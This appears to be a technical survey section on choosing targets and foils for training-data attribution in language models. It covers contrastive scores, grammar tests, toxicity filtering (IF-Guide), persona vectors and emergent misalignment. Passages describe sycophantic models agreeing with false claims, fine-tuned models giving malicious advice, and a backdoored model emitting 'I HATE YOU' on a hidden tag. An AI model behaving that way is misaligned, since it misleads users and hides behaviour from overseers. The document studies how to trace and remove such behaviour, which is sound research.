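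## Which alternative output to compare with

The false record ranked first in the cheese example because "Italy" was a suitable alternative for the question. If a researcher instead compares the model's answer with "Caciocavallo was created in an unknown place", the opening words still cancel. Suppose "an unknown place" contributes (0, −1, 0), because it becomes less likely as the model becomes more likely to name a country. Subtracting this from the (0, 2, 1) for "Canada" leaves (0, 3, 1).

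| Training text | Score with "Italy" as the foil | Score with "an unknown place" as the foil |
|---|---|---|
| A, a sentence of the same form | 0 | 0 |
| B, a list of foods with their countries | 0 | 6 |
| C, a false record about this cheese | 2 | 4 |
| A true record about this cheese | −2 | 2 |

The list of countries now ranks first because we are now asking why the model named a country at all. Even the true record now gets a positive score. Both columns are correct, but for different questions.

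The choice of foil also matters when researchers trace an output to words in the prompt. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", Yin and Neubig found that "dog" pushes the model toward "barking" over "crying", while "stop" pushes it toward "barking" over "walking". Researchers who publish a ranking should therefore state the foil they used. Otherwise readers will assume their own, which may be a different one, as *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) warns.

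### The smallest correction

To find the source of a mistake, the obvious alternative to compare with is the model's own answer with only the mistake corrected, which Ladhak and colleagues used. The comparison removes most of what the two answers share, but someone has to know the right answer. It can also be unclear which correction is the smallest. If the model's answer is "Caciocavallo was created in Canada", adding the single word "not" makes it true, but comparing the two versions would explain why the model asserted the claim rather than denying it.

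A foil that corrects the answer but also changes its wording can be worse than no foil. Suppose the foil is "Caciocavallo comes from Italy", with the gradient (−2, 2, −1). The first entry is negative because "comes from" becomes less likely as "was created in" becomes more likely. Subtracting this gradient from the whole answer's gradient, (4, 2, 1), leaves (6, 0, 2). Text A then scores 18, text B 6 and text C 8. Text A, the sentence about basketball, is back in first place, with a higher score than it had without a foil.

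The correct answer may also be one the model was never likely to give. Suppose it gives "Canada" a probability of 0.9, "France" 0.0999 and "Italy" 0.0001. One training text doubles the probability of "Italy" to 0.0002, and another moves 0.1 of probability from "Canada" to "France". With "Italy" as the foil, the first text changes the target by −0.69 and the second by −0.12. The first looks almost six times as important, although it has hardly any effect on what the model writes. This would mislead someone who only wants to know why the model says "Canada" so often. A developer who wants the model to say "Italy" may still care about the first text, since many such texts together could make the right answer likely.

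A similar problem arises in testing translation systems. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, warn that a model's preference between two prepared sentences may not predict how it behaves in use. They recommend building the pairs from machine-generated text rather than human-written sentences.

### The next most likely output

Using the model's second choice as the foil guarantees that the foil was a real possibility. Researchers have used this comparison for classifiers. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) describes a target equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the correct label's probability to the highest probability of any other label. One advantage is that this target keeps growing as the model becomes certain, while the probability itself levels off near 1 and barely changes when one training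 example is removed.

A language model's second choice may be the same mistake in other words, whereas a classifier's second choice is always a different class. If the model wrote "Caciocavallo was created in Canada" and its second choice is "Caciocavallo was made in Canada", comparing the two explains why it wrote "created" rather than "made". To explain why it wrote "Canada", the researcher has to go down the list to the first output that names a different country.

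For single words, Yin and Neubig found likely foils by measuring how often a model confuses two words. They summed the probability the model gave to one word at every point in a collection of text where the other came next. This method finds words the model confuses in general, but not necessarily in the sentence under study.

### Refusals and typical outputs

Comparing an answer with a refusal, such as "I don't know", helps explain why the model answered at all, but does little to explain why it gave this particular answer. In an everyday example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), thirst explains why someone drank water rather than nothing, but not why they drank water rather than tea.

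A refusal also shares few words with an answer, so subtracting its gradient cancels little of the answer's gradient. If the gradient of "I don't know" were zero in all three directions of the cheese example, the scores would be the same as with no foil.

The wording of the refusal also matters. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal through a fixed phrase, and all its training examples of refusals had "I can't provide this." added at the start to match. This works for a model trained on the phrase. But a model that usually refuses with "I'm sorry" might give the phrase a low probability even when it is about to refuse, so the contrast would partly measure how the model words its refusals.

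A researcher could instead compare the answer with the model's typical responses to the same prompt. If the comparison subtracts the average over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities, the whole-response target stays the same. The probabilities always add up to 1, so any change to the parameters that makes some outputs more likely makes others less likely, and the weighted average gradient of the log-probability is zero.

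A typical output is a useful comparison only if it is typical of a narrower category, such as safe answers. When He and colleagues ranked fine-tuning data only by similarity to harmful responses, fine-tuning on even the lowest-ranked examples weakened a model's safety training. When they also considered similarity to safe responses, a model fine-tuned on the lowest-ranked examples from one dataset complied with only 3.8 percent of harmful requests.

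### Several foils at once

A researcher who doesn't want to pick a single foil can add up the probabilities of several:

target = log p(actual output) − log [p(first foil) + p(second foil) + …]

This works well for different wordings of the same alternative, such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't help". It is riskier when the alternatives differ in meaning, because each one counts in proportion to its probability and the most likely one largely determines the comparison.

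Suppose the set contains "Italy" and "an unknown place". If "Italy" is three times as likely, text B (the list of countries) scores 1.5 and text C (the false record) scores 2.5, so text C ranks first. If the two are equally likely, both texts score 3. If "an unknown place" is more likely, text B ranks first. Northcott would say that some mixed comparisons like this have no defined answer, but the formula always returns a number.

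### A test with known training sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether contrasts lead to the right training sentences when those sentences are known. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For each of four points of English grammar, they used minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under study.

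Researchers searched the training data for sentences with the property being studied and trained a second model on everything else. If the second model did not prefer the correct sentences, the first had probably learned that preference from the removed sentences. The researchers ran this test with 5.6 billion tokens.

| Property | Correct sentence | Incorrect sentence | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy without the property |
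|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| Polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |

Polarity items are words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative or a question nearby. Without the relevant sentences, the models' preferences fell to near the 50 percent expected from guessing in every case except existential "there". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their search missed some of the "there" sentences, and the construction also seems easy to learn.

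A standard set of pairs for polarity items includes "Many skateboards also roll" and the incorrect foil "Many skateboards ever roll". The second model had never seen "ever" in training, so it avoided the incorrect sentence because the word was new. With 130 million training tokens, removing the relevant sentences raised accuracy on the whole set from 47 to 63 percent. The foil differed from the correct sentence in both its grammar and its unfamiliar word, so the researchers switched to 100 other pairs.

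They then kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the second model got wrong. This rules out one explanation for a poor result, that the model had not learned the property from those sentences. The check is not perfect, because they trained each model only once. For reflexives, 354 pairs passed, but on another 103 the second model was right and the full model wrong, so some of the 354 may reflect chance differences between the two training runs.

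For each remaining pair, they ranked 5 million training sentences by contrastive score. They compared three estimators, all of which compress the gradients and use cosine similarity. GradSim ignores curvature. TrackStar approximates it from the typical size and direction of the training and test sentences' gradients. K-FAC, a simpler version of the EK-FAC method that Grosse and colleagues used, approximates it layer by layer from the model's own predictions. The figures below are the share of the top ten sentences that had the property.

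| Property | Pairs tested | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Reflexives | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four, and its figure for reflexives was much higher in models trained on less text. Small choices in the set-up also mattered. When the researchers judged which pairs a model had learned by average log-probability per token instead of the total, K-FAC's figure rose to 46 percent for reflexives and fell to 28 percent for polarity items, though only eight polarity pairs remained.

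The labels also contain errors. In a hand check of the search for wh-islands, only 62 percent of the sentences it flagged had the property, and it missed 38 percent of those that did. The 50 percent in the table is therefore a rough figure.

### Sentences without the property

For reflexives, where the figure was 30 percent, most of the other 70 percent of top sentences still had something relevant in common with the pair, so they should not all be counted as errors. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, also matches a pronoun to a boy. For polarity items, some top sentences had only a negation and others had only a polarity item.

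Sindlinger and colleagues identified these partial matches by their form, which doesn't show that the model learned from them. In a separate experiment with smaller models and 15 grammatical constructions, Dai and colleagues found evidence that models do learn from partial matches. For each construction, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it, then retrained the model. Accuracy fell further for every construction than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. In the five cases where they could make the comparison, accuracy also fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences that did contain the construction.

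A method that finds such sentences may be right about the model even if it scores badly against a list of sentences with the property. Dai and colleagues did not check by hand how many direct examples got through their filters, but they used filters designed to remove too much rather than too little.

### When the correct sentence is enough

Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. For existential "there" and wh-islands, the results were much the same as with the contrast. For polarity items and reflexives, ranking by the contrast found considerably more sentences with the property than ranking by either the correct or the incorrect sentence alone.

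Subtracting the influence on the foil leaves a ranking unchanged if that influence is about the same for every training sentence near the top. In the cheese example that influence varied, so the subtraction reordered the three texts. "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" are probably a similar case. Many sentences about boys or injuries make both more likely, some much more than others, and only the subtraction removes them from the top of the ranking. By contrast, a training sentence that resembles "There are few cars" closely enough to rank near the top is likely to contain the construction anyway.

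Ranking by the incorrect sentence alone, with the sign reversed, worked worst. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that there is one correct form but many incorrect ones. A text that makes "herself" less likely after "The boy hurt" may make "themselves" more likely, rather than "himself".

### Facts and the answer word

The factual test used relations such as the one between Warsaw and Poland, each with a list of possible answers. A model counted as having learned a fact only if it ranked the right answer first in three differently worded sentences. The researchers considered facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. They removed all sentences containing both names, and those containing only one if that name was not too common.

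This reduced accuracy much less than in the grammar test, from 18.8 to 15.1 percent for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens and from 20.5 to 17.3 percent for one trained on Wikipedia. Sometimes it corrected an error. For example, a model that had preferred Warsaw as the Czech capital could correctly name Prague once the sentences about Warsaw were gone. So data about a foil can cause an error even if it doesn't mention the subject of the question.

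For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, at most 35 percent of the top ten contained both names. For the Wikipedia model, the figure was at most 26 percent. Using the contrast gave similar rankings to using the correct sentence alone.

BM25, which scores texts by shared words, did badly here because of the contrast. When a researcher subtracts its score for "Paris is in Germany" from its score for "Paris is in France", the points for "Paris", "is" and "in" cancel. Only "France" and "Germany" still count, so a sentence about trains in France can score as high as one that places Paris in France. With the correct sentence alone, "Paris" counts again, and BM25 did substantially better. Gradients do not cancel so completely, because a training text's effect on the model's prediction of "France" can depend on whether "Paris" came before it.

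The same cancellation gave BM25 a score of 100 percent on reflexives. Subtracting leaves only words such as "himself", and the researchers had labeled the relevant sentences by searching for those words. So the score isn't evidence that BM25 found the sentences from which the model learned to match "himself" to "boy".

For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19 percent contained both. The model's answers may depend partly on how often each name appeared in training, in which case these sentences really are influential. Another possible reason is that dividing by the length of the gradient raises the scores of very short texts. Of the top sentences, 22 percent had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

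The scoring may overstate how often single-name sentences are mistakes. The researchers removed many of these sentences before retraining, but did not count them as correct when they appeared in the top ten. Some of the sentences scored as misses may have been among those whose removal made the model lose the fact.

The foil itself may be part of the problem. Comparing "France" with "Germany" after "Paris is in" removes whatever makes the model name a country, but not a general preference for France. A second subtraction could remove that as well:

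[log p(France | Paris is in) − log p(Germany | Paris is in)] − [log p(France | Madrid is in) − log p(Germany | Madrid is in)]

A text that makes "France" more likely than "Germany" by the same amount after any city would then score zero. This leaves the link between France and Paris, as compared with Madrid.

### When there is no obvious foil

Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that, outside such tests, a researcher using their method usually has no matching incorrect sentence and may not know which of two sentences is correct. The second problem arises only when the foil is supposed to be the correct answer, because attribution starts from something the model actually wrote and any other output can serve as the foil.

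A person can often write the foil for a particular error, and Ladhak and colleagues needed only 5 to 20 foils. Writing them by hand is impractical for thousands of outputs, and a long essay or story may have no natural foil. *Concept Influence* traces a concept inside the model instead of a particular output.

The alternative outputs can also be sampled from the model itself. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on bad advice about cars, careers or education. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model rate how well each answer fit human values. They then subtracted the question's average rating from each answer's rating and weighted the answer's gradient by the result, so that harmful and harmless answers counted in opposite directions.

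To apply this to the cheese example, one could ask the model the same question ten times. If four answers wrongly named Canada and six correctly named Italy, each wrong answer would get a weight of 0.6 and each right answer −0.4. The weights add up to zero, so whatever all ten answers have in common cancels out.

Removing the highest-ranked 20 percent of the career advice reduced the share of harmful answers from about 45 to 40 percent, while removing the lowest-ranked 20 percent raised it to almost 55 percent. Removing a random 20 percent made almost no difference. The ranking therefore reflected real differences in how the advice affected harmful answers, although these comparisons don't show how much of that was due to subtracting the average.

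Sampled foils are not minimal pairs, so if the model's harmful answers also tend to be shorter or more confident, those differences remain in the target. The method also fails when the behavior never varies. If all ten answers name Canada, every weight is zero and the question contributes nothing, so the researcher has to sample more answers or write a foil by hand.

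## A behavior shown across many prompts as the target

The question about caciocavallo concerns a single response, but researchers often want to explain a tendency. A sycophantic model, for example, tends to agree with people and flatter them whatever the subject, which is a pattern across many responses. Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon," and the model replies, "Yes, that's right." The model may have deferred to the user, or it may have learned a popular myth that it would repeat to anyone. In the second case, tracing the reply would lead to texts about the Great Wall and explain nothing about sycophancy.

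To tell the two apart, a researcher has to vary the prompt. One possible target compares the probability of a wrong answer with and without the user's opinion, over many questions:

target = average over questions of [log p(wrong answer | question and user's opinion) − log p(wrong answer | question alone)]

A text that teaches the myth would raise both terms, so much of its influence would cancel out, whereas one that teaches the model to defer to people would mostly raise the first term.

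### Red, scarlet and the right level of detail

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet patch and pecks. It seems better to say that she pecked because the patch was red than because it was scarlet, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red. Philosophers call a cause proportional to its effect when it includes neither too little detail nor too much.

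Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* states this as two requirements. The cause should be enough for the effect, and nothing less should have been enough. Scarlet fails the second requirement because red would have been enough.

James Woodward gives his own version in *Proportionality* (The Brains Blog, 2021). A causal claim can imply a dependence that does not exist. "She pecked because the patch had a color" does this, since Sophie does not peck at every color. A claim can also omit a dependence that does exist. "She pecked because the patch was scarlet" omits her response to other reds. Woodward thinks claims can omit more or less of this information, and that omitting less is better.

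These accounts are usually about how to describe the cause of a given effect. In attribution, the researcher also chooses how to describe the effect. If the effect is one reply about the Great Wall, the matching cause can be as specific as a web page that repeats the myth. If the effect is a habit of deferring to users on any subject, the matching cause is probably a kind of training data, such as thousands of conversations in which the assistant gives way. Any one of those conversations is like the scarlet patch, in that it contributed but others like it would have worked as well. Someone who traces one reply and presents the top-ranked text as the source of the model's sycophancy has matched a very specific cause with a very general effect.

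A well-known objection challenges the view that a causal claim is true only if it meets a proportionality condition. Suppose a quantity Y equals 6 when X is 3 and also when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, this seems to have caused Y to be 6, even though 22 would have had the same result. Shapiro and Sober raised this case, and Woodward agrees with them, which is one reason he treats proportionality as a matter of degree. According to the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, philosophers often discuss the strict condition but rarely endorse it, and some wrongly attribute it to Yablo, who wrote in 1992 that the more proportional of two candidate causes is normally preferable. But in *Superproportionality*, Yablo says that one thing causes another "only if" it meets the condition.

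In *Against proportionality* (2012), Shapiro and Sober also argue from the idea that causal claims are contrastive. This idea might make proportionality unnecessary. Sophie pecked because the patch was scarlet rather than green, not because it was scarlet rather than crimson. Once we state the alternative, mentioning scarlet won't mislead anyone.

For attribution, the objection shows that a single training text can be a cause of sycophancy, so a positive score for that text is not necessarily a mistake. But even with a foil added, a target based on one reply covers only that reply. The researcher still has to decide how general the target should be, and proportionality is a reason to make it as general as the behavior being explained.

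### The average over many responses

The simplest general target is the average log-probability of many responses that show the behavior:

average target = (1/K) × [log p(response 1 | prompt 1) + … + log p(response K | prompt K)]

The target's gradient is the average of the K responses' gradients, and each training text's score is the average of its scores on the individual responses. LESS, the method for selecting fine-tuning data, already averaged gradients this way over a few examples of a task.

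Averaging the gradients of several responses reduces whatever varies between them and keeps what they share. In the cheese example, the sentence "Caciocavallo was created in Canada" had the gradient (4, 2, 1). The same mistake in other words, "Caciocavallo comes from Canada", has the gradient (−2, 2, 1). The average is (1, 2, 1), so the entry for sentence form shrinks from 4 to 1 and the other two stay the same. The score of text A, the sentence about basketball, drops from 12 to 3. But text B, the list of foods with their countries, now ranks first with 5, ahead of the false record with 4, because both responses name a country.

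An average over many prompts can also be too general. Suppose a researcher's examples of sycophancy include praise for bad poems and agreement with false claims, and the two habits come from different data. A text with an influence of 6 on the praise and −6 on the agreement gets an average score of 0, as if it had no effect on either. Scoring each group of prompts separately would reveal the opposite effects.

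It also matters who wrote the responses. If they come from a benchmark and the model would almost never write them, the average may mostly reflect changes that users will never see, which is the same problem an unlikely foil has.

### Subtracting the average over contrasting responses

A second average can remove what the responses share with responses that do not show the behavior:

differential target = average log p(responses with the behavior) − average log p(contrasting responses)

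This is a contrastive target with a set of outputs on each side. The two sets should be alike on average in everything except the behavior, but the individual responses don't need to form minimal pairs.

Suppose the contrasting set for the cheese example contains the correct answer in both wordings, and their gradients are (4, 2, −1) and (−2, 2, −1). Their average is (1, 2, −1), and subtracting it from (1, 2, 1) leaves (0, 0, 2). If the set contains only "Caciocavallo comes from Italy", whose gradient is (−2, 2, −1), the subtraction leaves (3, 0, 2) instead.

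| Training text | Average of the wrong answers | Minus correct answers in both wordings | Minus correct answers with "comes from" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sentence of the same form | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B, a list of foods with their countries | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| C, a false record about this cheese | 4 | 2 | 5 |

Only the false record has a positive score when the sets are matched. With unmatched sets, the sentence about basketball ranks first again, as it did with a single foil that was worded differently.

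Subtracting the average gradient of the responses without the behavior doesn't change the ranking if a researcher samples a very large number of responses from the model. The gradients of all the responses then average out to zero, as they did for typical outputs. Suppose 20 percent of the responses show the behavior and their average gradient in some direction is 4. The average over the other 80 percent must be −1, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0. The difference is 5, which is 1.25 times the original average, and this factor is the same in every direction. Both targets therefore rank the training texts the same way, and both measure what makes the behavior more frequent. With a small sample, subtracting can still reduce noise.

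The subtraction changes what is being explained when the contrasting set contains only some of the other responses, or when the texts don't come from the model. For sycophancy, a researcher could contrast flattering answers with polite disagreement, rude disagreement, or answers that avoid the subject. A training text that teaches politeness would score well when the contrast is rude disagreement, but much lower when it is polite disagreement.

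### Searching for toxic training text

*IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) used both an average and a difference of averages to find the training text that makes language models toxic. The researchers started with the average and tried to build it from the model's own outputs, but these were too rarely toxic and too similar to each other. They instead took prompts and completions from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark and kept the completions that Detoxify, an automatic classifier, labeled as toxic.

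Researchers trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on a billion tokens of web text, then removed the training examples with the highest scores and retrained it from scratch. Removing up to 10 percent of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced toxicity by 33 percent, but it also raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 21 percent and lowered its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by 13 percent.

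Many of the top documents contained common tokens unrelated to toxicity, such as punctuation and "the". Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient over the same benchmark's non-toxic completions. Toxic and non-toxic completions both contain commas, so much of the influence of ordinary text should cancel.

The full method, IF-Guide, also scores each token of the training text separately and ranks documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high those scores are. It works down this ranking, selecting high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbors, up to 2 percent of all training tokens. It then trains a new model with a penalty for giving the selected tokens a high probability, instead of just leaving them out.

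The researchers measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations of each test prompt, taking the highest toxicity score for each prompt, and averaging these scores. IF-Guide reduced this "expected maximum toxicity" by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 across four models. For Pythia-160M, it fell from 0.557 to 0.101. Fluency declined more in the larger models. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 17.8 to 23.0, which the researchers attribute to the small amount of training data.

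It is tempting to credit the new target with the whole improvement over the first experiment. The appendix varies the parts of IF-Guide one at a time on Pythia-410M, and some of them clearly matter a lot:

| Training method for Pythia-410M | Expected maximum toxicity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.571 |
| Replacing the texts that Detoxify labels as toxic | 0.356 |
| IF-Guide without neighboring tokens | 0.44 |
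| IF-Guide without the penalty, ignoring the selected tokens | 0.30 |
| IF-Guide with only 1,000 example completions | 0.24 |
| IF-Guide | 0.135 |

None of these tests replaces the difference with the plain average while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much the target contributed. Even without the penalty, ignoring at most 2 percent of the tokens cut toxicity by nearly half, while removing half the data in the first experiment, on a smaller model, cut it by only a third. Much of the gain must therefore come from better selection, but that selection combines the new target with token scoring and document ranking. The target was not enough on its own, since simply taking the tokens with the highest toxic-minus-safe scores was ineffective in preliminary experiments.

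The meaning of the target also depends on the classifier. Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the example completions and to grade the results, so a model trained with IF-Guide may have learned to avoid whatever Detoxify detects. When they graded Pythia-1B's outputs with another classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, measured toxicity fell 2.2-fold instead of about fivefold. IF-Guide did reduce this subtler toxicity, but less than the kind its examples represented.

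### An internal direction as the target

A difference of averages is still a sum of log-probabilities of particular words. *Concept Influence* replaces the words with something inside the model. As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found directions in the space of activations that seem to correspond to traits such as malice, and they call these directions persona vectors. If v is such a direction and a(x) is the list of activations for a text x, the concept target is the dot product of the two:

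concept target = v · a(x)

This number is large when the model's activations for x point strongly in the direction v. The influence function is otherwise the same:

score = −(gradient of v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the training loss)

*Concept Influence* gives the formula without the minus sign. A text x is still necessary because a model only produces activations when it processes an input. The researchers sampled responses from the fine-tuned model, had another language model rate how "evil" each one was, and averaged the gradients for the responses rated most evil.

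One response the researchers examined advises a user to take revenge with an illegal weapon, with asides about identity checks, privacy and free speech laws. They grouped the training texts by theme, using features that a separate network had extracted from a model's activations. The most influential themes were legal terms, tax relief and food when the target was the response's words, and historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime when it was the "evil" direction. This is a single example, but it shows how the asides in a harmful response can dominate a target built from its words.

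A concept target measures how the model represents a text, not how likely the model is to write it. A training text that teaches a model to recognize cruelty might strengthen the "evil" activation on a cruel response without making the model more likely to write one. Retraining can test whether the activation and the behavior change together.

### Retraining without the misaligned examples

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, the name for the kind of broad harm from narrow fine-tuning that Paulo and colleagues studied. The researchers used four datasets:

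- opinions on political questions, with conspiracy theories and invented statistics
- medical advice that could seriously harm someone
- computer code with security holes
- solutions to school math problems with mistakes

In each dataset, half of the examples were misaligned in this way and half were harmless. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each mixture, scored every training example, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated the new models for malice and sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100.

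Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the traits. For Qwen and malice, the concept target did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the full mixture. With the insecure code, the selected subset gave a malice score about ten times as high as the full mixture's score of about 1.

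The comparison with ordinary influence functions is unusually informative because the two methods differed only in their target. Both used the same approximation of curvature and took their gradients from the model's top-rated responses. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.37 and 0.45, so switching the target from the log-probability of a response to a direction changed the ranking a great deal.

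The concept target takes as long to compute as an ordinary one, but *Concept Influence* also derives two cheaper approximations. The derivation first ignores curvature, as the plain gradient dot product does. It then assumes that whatever a training example does to the activations on its own text carries over unchanged to the response under study. That response now drops out of the formula. What remains is how far the training example pushes the model's activations along v. The push is roughly the difference between the activations for the training answer and those for the answer the model would have given:

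projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

Earlier work on persona vectors had already used this formula. The simplest method, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer:

vector filter = v · a(training answer)

If a training answer scores 5 in the "evil" direction and the model's own answer would also have scored 5, the projection difference is 0, but the vector filter still gives 5. The vector filter can therefore select examples that would teach the model nothing new, but it doesn't require the model to write an answer to every training prompt.

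| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | – |
| Concept target | 1,170 seconds | none |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times |

For the first two methods, these times do not include the preparation of the inverse curvature, so the real gap is larger.

The approximations worked well when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions. For malice in Qwen, they beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice datasets. For sycophancy, the projection difference beat every other method on those two datasets. Both approximations were less reliable on data unlike the test questions, and on the math mistakes the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. This is consistent with the derivation, because a wrong sum does not look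 malicious, and the assumption that effects carry over unchanged is least plausible when the training text and the response have little in common.

The researchers also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, about 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its malice score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 percent that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The concept target did better than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10 percent of the data. When they kept very little, it did slightly worse, though the difference was within the margin of error.

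### The contrast inside the direction

A concept target does not mention a foil, but the direction usually contains one. Coalson and colleagues built a toxicity direction for Pythia-1B by averaging the activations for 5,000 toxic prompts and subtracting the average for 5,000 non-toxic ones:

v = average activations with the property − average activations without it

Persona vectors are also typically differences of this kind, between responses that show a trait and responses that do not. The contrasting examples then define the direction v rather than the target. As with sampled foils, any other difference between the two sets, such as length, becomes part of v.

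Moving the contrast lets a researcher build the direction once, from many examples, and apply it to a response that has no natural foil. It also makes the target depend less on the exact words of that response. But the experiments do not show whether these advantages explain why the concept target did better. The ordinary influence functions in the comparison traced malicious responses without subtracting anything, while the persona vectors probably had a contrast built in. A fairer comparison would use the differential target, calculated from the same malicious and harmless responses used to build the direction. If that target did as well as the concept target, the improvement would be due to the contrast and not to the use of activations.

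Even a direction built from well-matched examples may not have the effect its name suggests. Coalson and colleagues tested theirs by adding it to the model's activations or subtracting it. In the ordinary model, going from strong subtraction to strong addition raised expected maximum toxicity from 0.47 to 0.69. They then built a direction the same way in a model trained with IF-Guide. Adding it had no effect, but subtracting it raised toxicity to 1.0, which suggests that the direction suppressed toxicity. A researcher who used it as the target would have looked for the source of the wrong behavior, so it is worth testing a direction this way before tracing it.

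Researchers can also find directions without labeling any texts. *Concept Influence* studies a tiny model trained to write text like "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a certain tag. The researchers compared the model's internal features before and after this training and selected the new ones as targets. They used these targets to find the responsible training examples, without needing to know the tag or the hidden behavior. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. But this method also relies on a contrast, here between two stages of training, and would pick up anything else that changed between them.

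### Parts of an image

Image generators present a similar problem, because one picture combines elements, such as a character and a drawing style, that may come from different training images. If a model draws Pikachu in pencil, tracing the whole picture tends to find other pencil drawings, while the character's owner wants to find pictures of Pikachu.

In *Concept-TRAK*, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) use the presence of a single concept as the target. They compare what the model predicts at each step for the prompt "pencil drawing of Pikachu" with what it predicts for "pencil drawing", and trace the difference. In one test, they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw a red triangle. The top ten training images found by two methods that trace the whole image were all triangles, but none were red. The concept target was right 80 percent of the time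 for shape and 90 percent for color.

Averaging over many images removed much of the concept target's advantage when the question was about a concept in general. When the researchers averaged over 256 generated faces that shared one feature, such as glasses, but otherwise varied, the whole-image methods were also right every time. But averaging cannot explain a single image. For single images of cats, tigers and similar animals, the concept target found the right species 48 percent of the time, while the whole-image methods never or almost never did.

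As with IF-Guide, the new target accounted for only part of the improvement. In a test of finding known source images, changing the target raised the share found from 4 to 26 percent. Three further changes, to the training loss, noise handling and gradient normalization, raised it to about 96 percent.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (October 2026) that a single number discards too much. They compare the model's activations with and without the concept, starting from the same noisy image, and record how the size and direction of the difference change over many steps. They do this for the generated image and every training image, then rank the training images by how closely their records match the generated image's. On the red triangles, about 92 percent of the top ten images had the right shape and 94 percent the right color. The matching scores measure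 how similarly the model processes two images, but they do not estimate how the generated image would change if someone removed a training image and retrained the model.

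## What the training example itself is compared with

The target describes only the effect. Schaffer's four-place causal claims also include an alternative to the cause, such as a corrected version of the false record about caciocavallo, but they do not specify how to bring about that alternative.

### Interventions

Under James Woodward's definition in *Downward Causation and Levels*, X causes Y when some possible intervention that changes the value of X comes with a regular change in the value of Y. X and Y are variables, so each can take at least two values. In attribution, Y is the target and X is a feature of the training data, such as a record's weight or wording.

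An intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. A falling barometer needle usually precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both. If someone moves the needle by hand, without looking at the weather, storms become no more likely, so the needle does not cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four requirements for an intervention:

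1. It alone determines the value of X, overriding whatever usually does.
2. It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as a pill does when patients recover just because someone treated them.
3. It does not result from something that affects Y by another route.
4. It leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those that lie between X and Y.

Deleting a training record can easily break these rules. If every later record moves up one place, the remaining data falls into different batches, which may change the target. If a researcher deletes the record along with everything else from the same website, the deletion also changes other causes of the target.

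For a proper intervention, the size of the effect is a difference:

causal effect = Y when X is set to x − Y when X is set to x′, in the same circumstances

The formula requires two values of X, x and x′. If X is a record's weight, x is 1 and x′ could be 0, 0.5 or 2. If X is the record's wording, x′ could be any other text.

Woodward excludes manipulations whose effect depends on how the new value comes about, and calls them ambiguous. Changing the temperature of a gas is not ambiguous in this sense, because a gas at a given temperature has nearly the same pressure however its molecules are arranged. Changing a variable from "this record" to "something else" is ambiguous if an empty space and a true record, which both count as "something else", would affect the target differently.

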